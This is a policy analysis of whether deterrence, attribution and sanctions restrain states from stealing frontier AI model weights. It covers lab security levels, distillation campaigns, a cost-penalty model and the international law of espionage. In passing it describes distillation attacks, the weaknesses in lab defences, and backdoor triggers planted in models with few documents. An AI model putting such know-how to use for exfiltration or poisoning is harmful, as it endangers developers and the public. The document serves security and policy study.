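# Political costs, attribution and deterrence as limits on state theft of AI weights

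## State theft of AI weights and what might hold a capable state back

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. State theft of weights is the covert copying of those numbers by a government or by people working for one. A small number of companies own the frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and several governments employ hackers skilled enough to threaten those companies. A state that could steal weights may still choose not to if it expects the victim's government to find out, name it publicly and punish it. There is little direct evidence of how much protection that expectation adds to locks and monitoring, and the question remains open.

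### What a copy is worth

A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have bought some 15 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its network, but RAND judged this harder to keep secret than the weights. An engineer can memorise it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

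Governments have little financial motive to steal model weights. Banerjee argued in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Other states would also have little reason to buy the weights if freely downloadable models were only a couple of months behind the frontier. A state has stronger reasons to steal a model for its own use. It could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, then run it for mass surveillance or weapons development where the developer cannot monitor it. The state might also obtain an unreleased model. If that model multiplies the pace of AI research at the developer, it could do something similar for a country that is behind.

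In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an unreleased model of this kind, "Model 2", which its staff use heavily and which it has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how far a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, a model that selected outside partners can use. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

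Intelligence services have a further interest in AI companies' discoveries. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that an adversary who obtained the same discoveries, through theft or its own research, could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive Western data.

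A stolen model becomes outdated when the developer trains a better one, and the thief then has to wait or steal again. Banerjee expected the weights to reveal little about how their developer made them, though an intruder who had reached the weights would probably have taken the research secrets too.

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, nobody can take them back, because the copies can sit on any number of machines beyond the reach of a court. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Nobody has tied either leak to a government, but a developer could not reverse a theft by a state either. Sanctions imposed afterward might deter the next thief, but they would not recover the weights, so penalties can protect a model only if the prospect of them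 deters the thief beforehand.

### Copying, distilling and sabotaging

People use the phrase "stealing AI" for several different acts, and the evidence about one often does not carry over to another.

To copy the weights, a thief has to break into the developer's systems or recruit someone inside, reach the machines that store the weights, and move terabytes of data out.

*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as capturing a model's outputs, with as much of its reasoning as possible, and training a different model on them. This needs no break-in, because the distiller signs up as a customer, sends prompts in bulk and keeps the answers. Anthropic reserves the term "distillation attack" for extraction that is systematic and unauthorised and that evades controls such as regional restrictions. It considers an attack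 successful if it captures roughly 10,000 transcripts and brings a real improvement in the copying model on high-risk tasks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). As part of Washington's response to distillation, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA issued a warning in September 2026 that accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

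Distillation produces an imitation of a model, and the developer can partly control how good that imitation is. Anthropic, for example, shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. Outsiders cannot distill a model that has no outside users, such as Model 2, so they would have to copy its weights. In its August risk report, summarised by ai.rud.is, Anthropic warned that tighter customer checks and better defences against distillation make weight theft more attractive. If that is right, a government that stops distillation should expect more attempts to steal weights.

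Sabotage damages or alters a system, for example by corrupting a training run or planting a hidden flaw in a finished model. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classed both the unauthorised removal of weights and their malicious modification as types of "critical safety incident". That makes sense for a company's emergency plan, but the difference matters greatly to a government choosing a response. Copying weights is espionage and leaves the victim's system working, while sabotaging a rival's AI programme raises separate questions of force and escalation.

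### How well the laboratories are defended

In a 2024 study, RAND sorted attackers into five classes and matched them with five levels of security. A laboratory is at a given level if it can probably stop the matching class of attacker. The first class is amateurs, the third is cybercrime syndicates, and the fourth is ordinary operations by leading state hacking services. The fifth, called "a top-tier state attacker" here, is top-priority operations by the very best of those services. RAND pictured such an operation as the work of about a thousand specialists over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and with access and infrastructure that the state had built up over decades. At the time, RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing defences might take around five years to develop.

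In the newest assessment, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. At that level, Faisal explained, a company can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, who formerly worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026) also quotes this remark in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Rosen added that stronger measures, such as isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access, could slow model development, which helps to explain why companies have been slow to adopt them.

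Anthropic disputed the ratings, objecting that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. RAND may well have missed controls it could not see, so the exact score is somewhat uncertain. The general conclusion is firmer because Anthropic had already conceded it. In its August risk report, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws from the scope of its protections, and said that no frontier developer met that standard.

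AI companies are strengthening their security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in April, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and limited how fast data can leave. Because weights are large files, limiting transfer speed gives defenders time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to copy out. Even so, attackers much weaker than a state can still break into AI companies. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers in India broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. Breaking in is the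 first step toward stealing weights, though an attacker would still have to do much more to get them out.

So if top-tier states have left frontier weights alone, the strength of the locks is unlikely to be the whole reason.

### What the public record can and cannot tell

Capable states may already have stolen frontier weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, said that as of December 2025 nobody had confirmed and publicly documented such a theft. In the year since, no government or developer appears to have announced one, and the journalists who covered the laboratories' defences in December 2026 still described theft as a future danger.

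In Paris in 2025, US vice president JD Vance said that "authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Anthropic quoted the line when it set out its position on models with downloadable weights. Vance named no model or victim, and his words could equally describe distillation, the theft of research secrets or the copying of weights, so they don't confirm that any state has copied weights.

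The lack of public reports of states stealing AI weights has at least four possible explanations. States may have held back, tried and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing. A victim may also have noticed a theft and kept quiet, to protect its customers' confidence or because an intelligence agency asked it to.

A little arithmetic shows how much the last two matter. Suppose each successful theft has a probability *q* of becoming public within the period, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* thefts becomes public is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 0.9, two thefts would both stay secret only 1% of the time, so hearing nothing would be strong evidence that no such thefts had taken place. If *q* is 0.2, both would stay secret 64% of the time, and an observer who heard nothing should hardly change their mind. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured *q*.

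There are hints both that a developer would detect a theft of its weights and that it might not. RAND expected the size of the weights to make copying easier to monitor. But Anthropic learned of a small breach in 2026 through an outside tip, and closed the gap within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key that let them use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The contractors took no weights, and a professional intelligence service would presumably have tried harder to stay hidden.

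Even if an observer could rule out every explanation except restraint, the reason for it would remain unclear. A state may leave the weights alone because it fears the consequences, or because distillation and free models already give it most of what it wants. When Anthropic explained its security push of April 2026, it described its Mythos model as capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. The clean record up to December 2025 therefore covers years when the weights were less valuable, and a state that left them alone then may not do so now.

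### Two kinds of deterrence and two opposed claims

Strategists distinguish two ways of discouraging an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, so an attacker sees little point in trying. Limits on outbound data and on staff access to weights are examples, and they obstruct even an attacker who does not fear punishment. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences afterwards, such as criminal charges, sanctions or the loss of trade. It does not obstruct the theft itself, so it works only if the thief believes that the victim will discover the theft, trace it to the right state and then act.

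Banerjee noted that laboratories would tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might have only "one chance" and would do better to save it for a valuable model. This would delay a theft without any government acting. Banerjee was not convinced, however, and suspected that attackers would get many chances because security is hard.

One of two opposed claims about political costs is that capable states steal whatever they can. On this view, the prize is large and states have always spied, so the threat of sanctions makes them more careful but doesn't change their decision to steal. If this is true, no thefts are publicly known because stealing weights is difficult or because states have hidden it, and only better technical security will keep the weights safe.

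The second claim is only that expected political costs restrain some capable states some of the time, depending on what they stand to lose and how likely they think exposure is. A single theft would not refute it. Supporting it requires cases in which a government had the means and a motive to steal but held off, or cut back after a threat, for reasons other than lack of interest or better defences. No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, so these cases have to come from elsewhere, mainly from the long record of Chinese hacking of American companies and the US response.

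## How a state weighs the theft against the penalty

Political costs restrain a state only when it expects them to outweigh what it would gain. A short inequality sets out the comparison. An attempt to steal a model pays if

*pV* − *K* > *d* · *a* · *r* · *L*

The left side is the expected gain, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the model's value to the thief, and *K* is the cost of the operation, including any tools and access the thief loses if the victim discovers the operation. The right side is the expected penalty, where *d* is the chance that the victim detects the operation, *a* is the chance that investigators then trace it to the right state, *r* is the chance that the victim's government then responds, and *L* is the harm the response does to the thief.

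### A worked example

In an invented example, *p* is 0.3, *V* is 100 and *K* is 5, so the thief expects to gain 25. If *d* is 0.6, *a* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.25, their product is 0.12, so the thief suffers a penalty about one time in eight. For the thief to expect a loss, the penalty must exceed 25 ÷ 0.12, or about 208, which is about twice what the model is worth.

| Case | *p* | *r* | Expected gain | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to deter |
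|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.12 | 208 |
| More reliable response | 0.3 | 0.75 | 25 | 0.36 | 69 |
| Better security | 0.1 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.12 | 42 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.36 | 14 |

Tripling the chance of a response divides the necessary penalty by three. Better security that lowers *p* to 0.1 divides it by five, because the cost of the operation then uses up half of what the thief can expect to win. Together, the two improvements divide the penalty by fifteen. Denial and punishment therefore reinforce each other, and a threat too weak to protect a poorly defended laboratory may be enough to protect a well-defended one. If *p* fell below 0.05, the attempt would not be worthwhile even for a thief who was certain to escape punishment.

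The chance of a penalty is the product of the chances of detection, attribution and response, so it cannot be higher than the lowest of the three. If the victim detected and traced every operation but *r* stayed at 0.25, the penalty needed to deter the theft would still be 100. Making a response certain, with detection and attribution unchanged, would reduce it to 52. If the thief is sure that nobody will respond, no threatened penalty will deter the theft.

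All of these quantities are the thief's own estimates. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye described deterrence as a psychological process that depends on perceptions and on how well each side communicates them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that the United States has never said what it would do if a state stole AI assets, so adversaries may reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable.

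The formula also applies the penalty whether or not the thief gets the weights out. If governments punished only successful thefts, a thief that failed would lose only *K*, and the penalty needed in the starting case would rise from 208 to about 694. A government also cannot simply choose a very large *L*, because sanctions that badly hurt a large economy also hurt the country imposing them. They are therefore less likely to be used, which lowers *r*. Nye observed that some companies fear reprisals and find it cheaper to tolerate the theft of their intellectual property.

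### What the thief gains, and for how long

*V* is the difference the stolen model makes, so it depends on what the state could have had without stealing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best models with freely downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

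A state that steals a newly released model therefore gets a lead of perhaps four to ten months over anyone with an internet connection. If limits on outbound data stretched the copying to 23 days, the copying alone would take almost a fifth of a four-month lead. In the worked example, if free models and distillation already gave the state 40 of the 100, *V* would be 60 and the penalty needed to deter the state would fall from 208 to about 108.

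These lags are measured between free models and released ones, and an unreleased model starts further ahead. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that China's motives to steal American AI had been limited until recently, but that this was changing. At the time, Anthropic had not let outsiders test its Mythos model, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn added that AI companies held thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which would make a break-in worthwhile even without the weights.

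Lohn thinks China's motives remain mixed. Beijing blocks American AI services, and by late April 2026 it had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Chinese leaders may fear depending on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis. They may also fear hidden triggers, which researchers have planted in models using as few as 250 documents. A thief would have trouble proving that a stolen model contained no such trigger, and would probably hesitate to use it for the most sensitive work.

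A stolen model also needs computing power to run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered what would happen if developers stopped increasing the computation they spend on training and instead used far more on inference, which is the running of a finished model. A theft would then save only the cost of training, which Ord estimated falls about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. At that rate, a saving of $100 million would shrink to $25 million after a year and about $6 million after two. At the scale of a leading AI company, running the model would cost much more than training it.

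Ord's scenario has only partly come true, because some companies have kept scaling up training. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 24 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. Ord also considered the possibility that developers would use heavy inference to produce better training data. The gains from that inference would end up in the weights, where a thief could copy them, so *V* could rise.

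In either case, the state still needs computing power to run the model, which matters particularly for China. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, export controls have left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power. A stolen model would compete with Chinese models for scarce chips. That limits its value most if the state wants to run it across a whole economy. An intelligence service looking for flaws in foreign software could manage with far fewer copies.

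AI research lies somewhere in between. Harjas (2026) argued in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a stolen automated researcher would erase the American lead. That might happen if the thief had enough chips to run many copies of the researcher and the experiments they proposed. With too few chips, the thief would do research somewhat faster but could still fall behind a developer running the same model on more hardware.

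### Punishment, denial, entanglement and norms

Nye described four mechanisms that lead states to hold back in cyberspace, and they affect different parts of the calculation. Punishment, one of the four, makes up the whole right side of the inequality. A government can punish a cyber operation without hacking, through diplomatic or economic measures. Nye thought that difficulties with attribution often slow and weaken the threat of punishment but do not remove it.

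Denial lowers *p* and raises *K*. Nye expected a major intelligence service to get through most defences given time and effort, so he thought denial worked better against small states and criminals. Defenders can still make a major power's operations more expensive, sometimes without knowing who is responsible. If a victim publishes the attacker's code, software makers can patch the flaws it exploits, and an expensive tool may become worthless. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* describes a more active approach, "persistent engagement", which aims to disrupt attacks and raise adversaries' costs.

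Entanglement means that the attacker depends on the victim, so harming the victim also harms the attacker. A Chinese attack that shut down the American power grid would damage China's economy through trade between the two countries, even if nobody retaliated. This damage doesn't depend on detection, attribution or a response, so none of the three probabilities reduces it. But copying a file breaks nothing, so entanglement probably does little to protect weights directly. It mainly gives China more to lose if the United States responds, which raises *L*.

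A state that violates a norm damages its reputation if someone identifies it as the culprit, even if no government imposes a sanction. The expected loss is therefore *d* · *a* · *N*, where *N* is the damage to its reputation. With *N* at 20, another invented number, the expected loss is 9.6, and the penalty needed in the starting case falls from 208 to about 128. This works only if other governments consider the act shameful, which they may not, since most of them spy too.

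Nye acknowledges that it is hard to show that any of these mechanisms caused a particular state to hold back, because that means reconstructing what the state would otherwise have done. In *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, Nye (2022) still called it simplistic to argue that deterrence does not work in cyberspace, since it works differently there than with nuclear weapons. In his earlier article, he expected a threat of punishment combined with effective defence to influence even a major power, which fits the arithmetic above.

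### Who decides, and what they have to lose

Groups within a state have different interests. The service that steals a model gets the credit, while exporters, banks and diplomats bear most of the penalty. Nye suggested that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different ideas of acceptable risk, and that cyber units in China's People's Liberation Army may see an attack differently from the country's economic agencies. If the service can act on its own authority, the relevant *L* is the harm to the service, which may be close to zero.

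Leaders can overrule their armed forces when a decision reaches them. Nye recounts that in 2009 the People's Liberation Army urged the government to sell some of China's large dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank objected that the sale would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank. An operation on the scale that RAND imagined for a top-tier attacker would presumably need approval from national leaders, which would give them a chance to weigh the penalty. They might not get that chance if a hacking unit stumbled on a badly protected copy of the weights during routine work.

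Even leaders who weigh everything may accept a terrible penalty if they think doing nothing would be worse. Nye's example is Japan in 1941. Trade with the United States did not prevent the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the American embargo contributed to it by convincing the Japanese that they faced strangulation unless they took a great risk. In such a case, *V* in the formula includes the disaster the thief hopes to avoid. If *V* rises from 100 to 500, the necessary penalty rises from 208 to about 1,208, which may be more than any government can impose.

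American controls on chip exports resemble the embargo in that they give China a stronger motive to acquire AI by other means, and Washington cannot threaten to impose restrictions already in force. The resemblance is limited because China still has a capable AI industry. Lohn also warned against assuming that Chinese leaders share the American fixation on having the most capable model, since they seem more interested in spreading cheap, adequate ones worldwide. A government with that aim has less reason to feel desperate about being some months behind. That could change if it came to believe that AI would soon speed up AI development.

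States also differ in how much a victim can harm them. China's growth depends on foreign trade, and Nye thought the ruling party's legitimacy depended on growth. North Korea has few links with the world economy, and decades of sanctions have left little more to restrict. Suppose the worst available penalty would do 300 units of harm to China and 20 to North Korea. If the chance of a penalty is 0.12, the expected harm is 36 for China and 2.4 for North Korea, so the same threat would deter China, but not North Korea, from an attempt worth 25.

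North Korea would also have less use for a frontier model, because it lacks the computing power to run one widely. If *V* were only 15, the attempt in the example would not be worthwhile even without a penalty. The weights might still be worth stealing to sell. Banerjee guessed that another state might pay $100 million or more for them, although he doubted that they were worth much to a buyer. Russia probably lies between the two, since it has more to lose than North Korea but has already been under heavy Western sanctions since 2022. The state with the most to gain from frontier weights may thus also be the most vulnerable to political penalties.

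### Later thefts and quieter ones

A threat that deters a theft now may only delay it. If the penalty in the starting case is 250, the expected penalty is 30, which is more than the expected gain of 25, so the state does not attempt the theft. A year later the laboratory has a model worth 150. The expected gain is now 40, which exceeds the expected penalty of 30, so the same threat no longer deters the state.

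Delaying a theft can still be useful, because models are matched quickly. A state that waits more than four months after a model's release may be able to download one that is just as good. In that case, the threat of a penalty has fully protected the first model, though it has done nothing to protect that model's successor.

The thief can also spend more on stealth. If spending another 5 on the operation halves the chance of detection to 0.3, the expected gain falls to 20 but the expected penalty falls from 30 to 15, so the gain again exceeds the penalty. Public evidence of this stealthier theft would look much the same as if the state had given up. Nye's account of the Russian hacking before the 2016 US election contains a similar puzzle. President Obama reportedly warned President Putin in September, and the US sent another warning over a special hotline eight days before the vote. Russian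 activity seemed to slow, and the administration claimed a success for deterrence. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals.

A state may instead choose a less risky method. Lohn describes hacking as one of several ways in which China acquires technology, alongside buying data and recruiting foreign experts. Distillation is another, and CNAS notes that it spares Chinese developers' own chips because the American company's computers produce the answers. Lohn could not say whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbid distillation, and that uncertainty makes punishment less likely.

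The scale of distillation suggests that many Chinese developers find it worthwhile. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This doesn't show that fear of punishment deterred anyone from stealing weights. Distillation is cheap, and the companies that do it are separate from the intelligence services that would be most able to steal weights. CNAS lists industrial espionage beside distillation as a route that China is already taking, so distillation may supplement espionage rather than replace it.

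## How international law and state practice treat espionage

A government that steals weights from a foreign company breaks the criminal law of that company's country, but it may not break international law. No treaty regulates spying in peacetime. The most influential guide to how existing law applies to cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 work by a group of legal experts. Under its Rule 32, quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's online entry *Peacetime cyber espionage*, cyber espionage by a state does not in itself violate international law, although "the method by which it is carried out might do so".

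The Manual is non-binding expert opinion. Jensen (2018), a member of the expert group, described how it worked in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. A NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Estonia convened the experts, who had to agree unanimously on the wording of each rule and recorded their disagreements in a commentary. More than fifty states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council, took part in meetings on the draft, but the experts did not have to follow their advice.

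On Rule 32, most of the experts thought that an operation that breaks another rule is unlawful even if its purpose is espionage. A minority thought spying was exempt from some of those rules. If the majority is right, the legality of weight theft depends on whether it violates the victim state's sovereignty, intervenes in its affairs, amounts to a use of force or breaches a treaty on trade secrets.

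### When an intrusion violates sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its territory, including the servers there, whoever owns them. Rule 4 of the Manual forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The commentary gives the example of an agent who enters a country and plants malware with a USB stick. Most of the experts thought cyber espionage by someone physically present in the country also broke the rule.

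For remote operations, the experts looked for harmful effects, which *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) lists as physical damage, loss of functionality and interference with inherently governmental functions. A hacker who copies weights from abroad causes none of these. The model keeps running, the company keeps its copy, and the British research institute Chatham House notes that a private company's activities are not among a state's "inherently sovereign functions".

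The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 09* describes a hypothetical case similar to weight theft. Intruders take hundreds of terabytes of technical data and other documents from technology companies in State A. After investigating for more than a year, State A concludes that a military unit of State B was responsible, with help from a diplomat at State B's embassy and an insider at one of the companies. The Toolkit finds State B responsible for the diplomat's spying, and for the insider's if the insider was acting on State B's instructions. It does not find State B responsible for a breach of international law by the military unit, which worked from State B's territory. By the same reasoning, a state that pays an engineer to carry weights out on a drive takes a greater legal risk than one whose hackers copy the same file over the internet.

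Some governments reject this distinction. France considers any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state a breach of sovereignty, and Iran has taken a similar position. The common position that the African Union (2024) issued for its 55 member states on 29 January 2024 declares unlawful "any unauthorized access" by a state to computer infrastructure on foreign territory, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024). On this view, a state breaks the law as soon as its hackers get in, before they have copied anything.

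Several scholars had already argued for a rule of this kind. Buchan (2016), in *The International Legal Regulation of State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, relied partly on the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sending warships into its waters to collect evidence of illegal minelaying. According to Buchan, the court found a violation because the entry was unauthorised, regardless of whether it caused damage.

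Kevin Jon Heller made the related argument in 2021 that sovereignty is a general rule, so it covers new technologies unless states create an exception, and that violating it has never required damage. Terry adopts this argument in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*. A foreign aircraft that crosses a border without permission violates sovereignty even if it harms nothing, and US State Department officials made the same point about the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. Terry also argues that a foreign state that takes data by spying is exercising a government's power on another country's territory, because that country's own authorities would often need a court order to obtain the data.

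Buchan argued that spying has not become lawful merely because nearly every state does it. A practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it openly and believe that the law permits it, and on Buchan's account espionage meets neither condition. States spy in secret, which gives others no chance to accept or reject a particular operation as a precedent, and they usually refuse to admit responsibility when exposed. After Edward Snowden leaked documents on the NSA's surveillance in 2013, President Obama defended the programme as necessary for national security and did not argue that international law allowed it.

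Jensen, by contrast, read the same history as showing that states outlaw the methods of espionage in their domestic law but have not treated espionage itself as a violation of sovereignty, even on their own soil. Jensen concluded that sovereignty means somewhat different things on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and that states can adapt it to cyberspace too.

Both arguments depend on interpreting states' silence. *Cyber espionage*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), found that most countries had said nothing about whether cyber espionage is lawful. Some of the evidence for the strict view is also weak. Terry counts China and Russia among its supporters because they rejected the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, over a clause that sometimes allows access to data in another country without that country's government's consent. Objecting to that clause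 does not mean they accept that their own hacking is unlawful.

Britain denies that there is a separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace. Wright set out this position in 2018, as attorney general, in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*. In a passage quoted by Just Security, he called sovereignty fundamental to the international system but was "not persuaded" that it created a specific ban on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. This position has little official support. France, Germany and Canada have explicitly disagreed, and when NATO reaffirmed in 2020 that sovereignty is a rule, Britain added a reservation. Kurosaki attributes the British position to the interests of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, whose work includes entering foreign networks without damaging them.

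The American position matters most for frontier weights, because American companies own most of the leading models. In 2021 the United States said that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but did not commit itself to treating sovereignty as an independent rule.

| Position | Who holds it | When remote access is unlawful | Remote copying of a company's weights |
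|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access | African Union, France | As soon as the intruder gets in | Unlawful |
| Harmful effects | Most Tallinn experts, Germany, Canada | When it causes damage, loss of function or interference with government functions | Probably lawful |
| No separate sovereignty rule | Britain | When it breaks another rule, such as the ban on intervention | Probably lawful |
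| Undecided | United States | "In certain circumstances" | Unclear |

An American president who wanted to call a theft of AI weights unlawful would first have to settle a legal question that the US government has left open. The president would also be condemning a method that American agencies use.

### Coercion, force and trade secrets

The ban on intervention protects a state's freedom to make its own political and economic choices. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that intervention is wrongful when a state uses coercion to influence such choices. The UK Government relied on this rule in *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022). But as Kurosaki observes, stealing weights takes away a strategic asset without forcing the victim's government to change any decision.

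Buchan proposed a wider definition, under which conduct is coercive if it seriously undermines a state's authority. He relied partly on a dispute in which Timor-Leste accused Australia of sending agents to seize confidential documents from the Australian office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste on a case against Australia. In 2014 the International Court of Justice found Timor-Leste's claim to protection plausible and ordered Australia not to interfere in its communications with its lawyers. The order was provisional and did not decide whether Australia had broken the law.

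Even Buchan's definition would probably not cover most frontier models. His argument concerns information that belongs to the state, and he found it harder to defend for information about a state's commercial dealings. Weights that a private company trained to sell are even further from the functions of government. The argument would be stronger for a model a defence ministry built for its own use. A thief that later used a stolen model to put pressure on the victim's government might commit an unlawful intervention, but the violation would be the pressure rather than the theft.

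The ban on the use of force is even less likely to cover espionage. Buchan did not analyse espionage under it, reasoning that spying involves no violence. Only sabotage might raise a serious question under it.

The most relevant treaty seems to be TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, there is no international consensus that TRIPS protects trade secrets against spying by a foreign state. It is also unclear whether a company could sue the thief's government in a domestic court or under an investment treaty. Governments are normally immune from lawsuits in foreign courts. The lawyers Erica Häger and Carolina Dackö argued in 2018 that a state that steals intellectual property is behaving like a business and should lose that immunity, but it would be risky for a company to rely on this argument.

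Whichever of these interpretations is correct, domestic criminal law forbids the theft. Prosecutors can charge the hackers, as State A does in the Toolkit's scenario, without showing that their government violated international law. Punishing them is much harder. *Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* calls US domestic law ineffective against such spying because US authorities lack the power to enforce it abroad and cannot hold the sponsoring state to account.

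### What the victim may do in return

If the theft is lawful under international law, the victim's government may respond only with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats, cancelling a summit or restricting trade in ways that no treaty forbids. If the theft is unlawful, the government may also take countermeasures, which would normally be illegal. It might suspend a treaty obligation towards the state responsible or disable the servers that hold the stolen model.

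Under the effects test, a hacker who copies weights from abroad causes no damage and so breaks no rule, but a victim who responds by disabling the hacker's servers does cause damage. The victim cannot justify that response as a countermeasure, because the original theft was lawful. Under the African Union's rule, the theft itself is unlawful, so the victim has grounds to respond. Britain holds that sovereignty imposes no separate limit on hacking, and on that view disabling a server may not require the same justification.

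Countermeasures also come with conditions. The victim must first call on the other state to meet its obligations and, unless the matter is urgent, give notice of what it intends to do. It must prove that the breach took place, and if it is wrong, it may have broken the law itself. It may not hack the computers of the other state's diplomats, even if one of them took part in the theft. The victim must also show, under a separate legal standard, that the thieves acted for the state it blames.

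The abstract of *Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* describes countermeasures as typically unavailable, because the spying may have ended by the time the victim can respond. If a company noticed the theft of its data while the copying was still under way, the intrusion would be continuing, but once the copying was finished, the victim's government would have to argue that the thief still had an obligation to it.

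That argument has some support. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's scenario, countermeasures must stop once the responsible state has met the obligations that follow from its breach, which can outlast the breach. In the dispute over its lawyer's documents, Timor-Leste asked the court to order Australia to return them and destroy every copy. A government could demand the same for stolen weights and keep its countermeasures in place until the thief complied. But it could not check that every copy was gone, so neither side would have a clear way to end the dispute.

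International law may not allow a victim's allies to take countermeasures on its behalf. Estonia has argued that it does, and New Zealand has shown some sympathy for this view. France rejects it, and Canada does not think enough states have acted on it to make it law. If Chinese hackers took weights from an American company, American allies could still impose their own sanctions, but they would have less legal justification for going further.

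The loss of countermeasures probably matters less for deterrence than it first appears. Many of the penalties that could hurt a large trading economy, such as sanctions, export controls and criminal charges, do not require a finding that the theft violated international law. Kurosaki acknowledges that the United States has used sanctions and indictments against state-linked hackers since 2014, but objects that each country imposes them under its own law, so they never amount to a joint judgement that the intrusion was wrongful. Such a judgement could bring more countries into the response, raising the penalty *L*, and could do more damage to the thief's reputation.

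### Whether "AI sovereignty" will change the rules

Kurosaki expects AI to push states towards the stricter view of sovereignty. "AI sovereignty" is a state's ability to develop, run and control AI systems without foreign dependence or manipulation. According to a CNAS index, governments in more than 50 countries had started nearly 130 programmes to achieve it by January 2026. They therefore have a growing stock of data and models to protect. But states that want to remain free to enter foreign networks have resisted the rule that would protect their own networks by making such entry unlawful.

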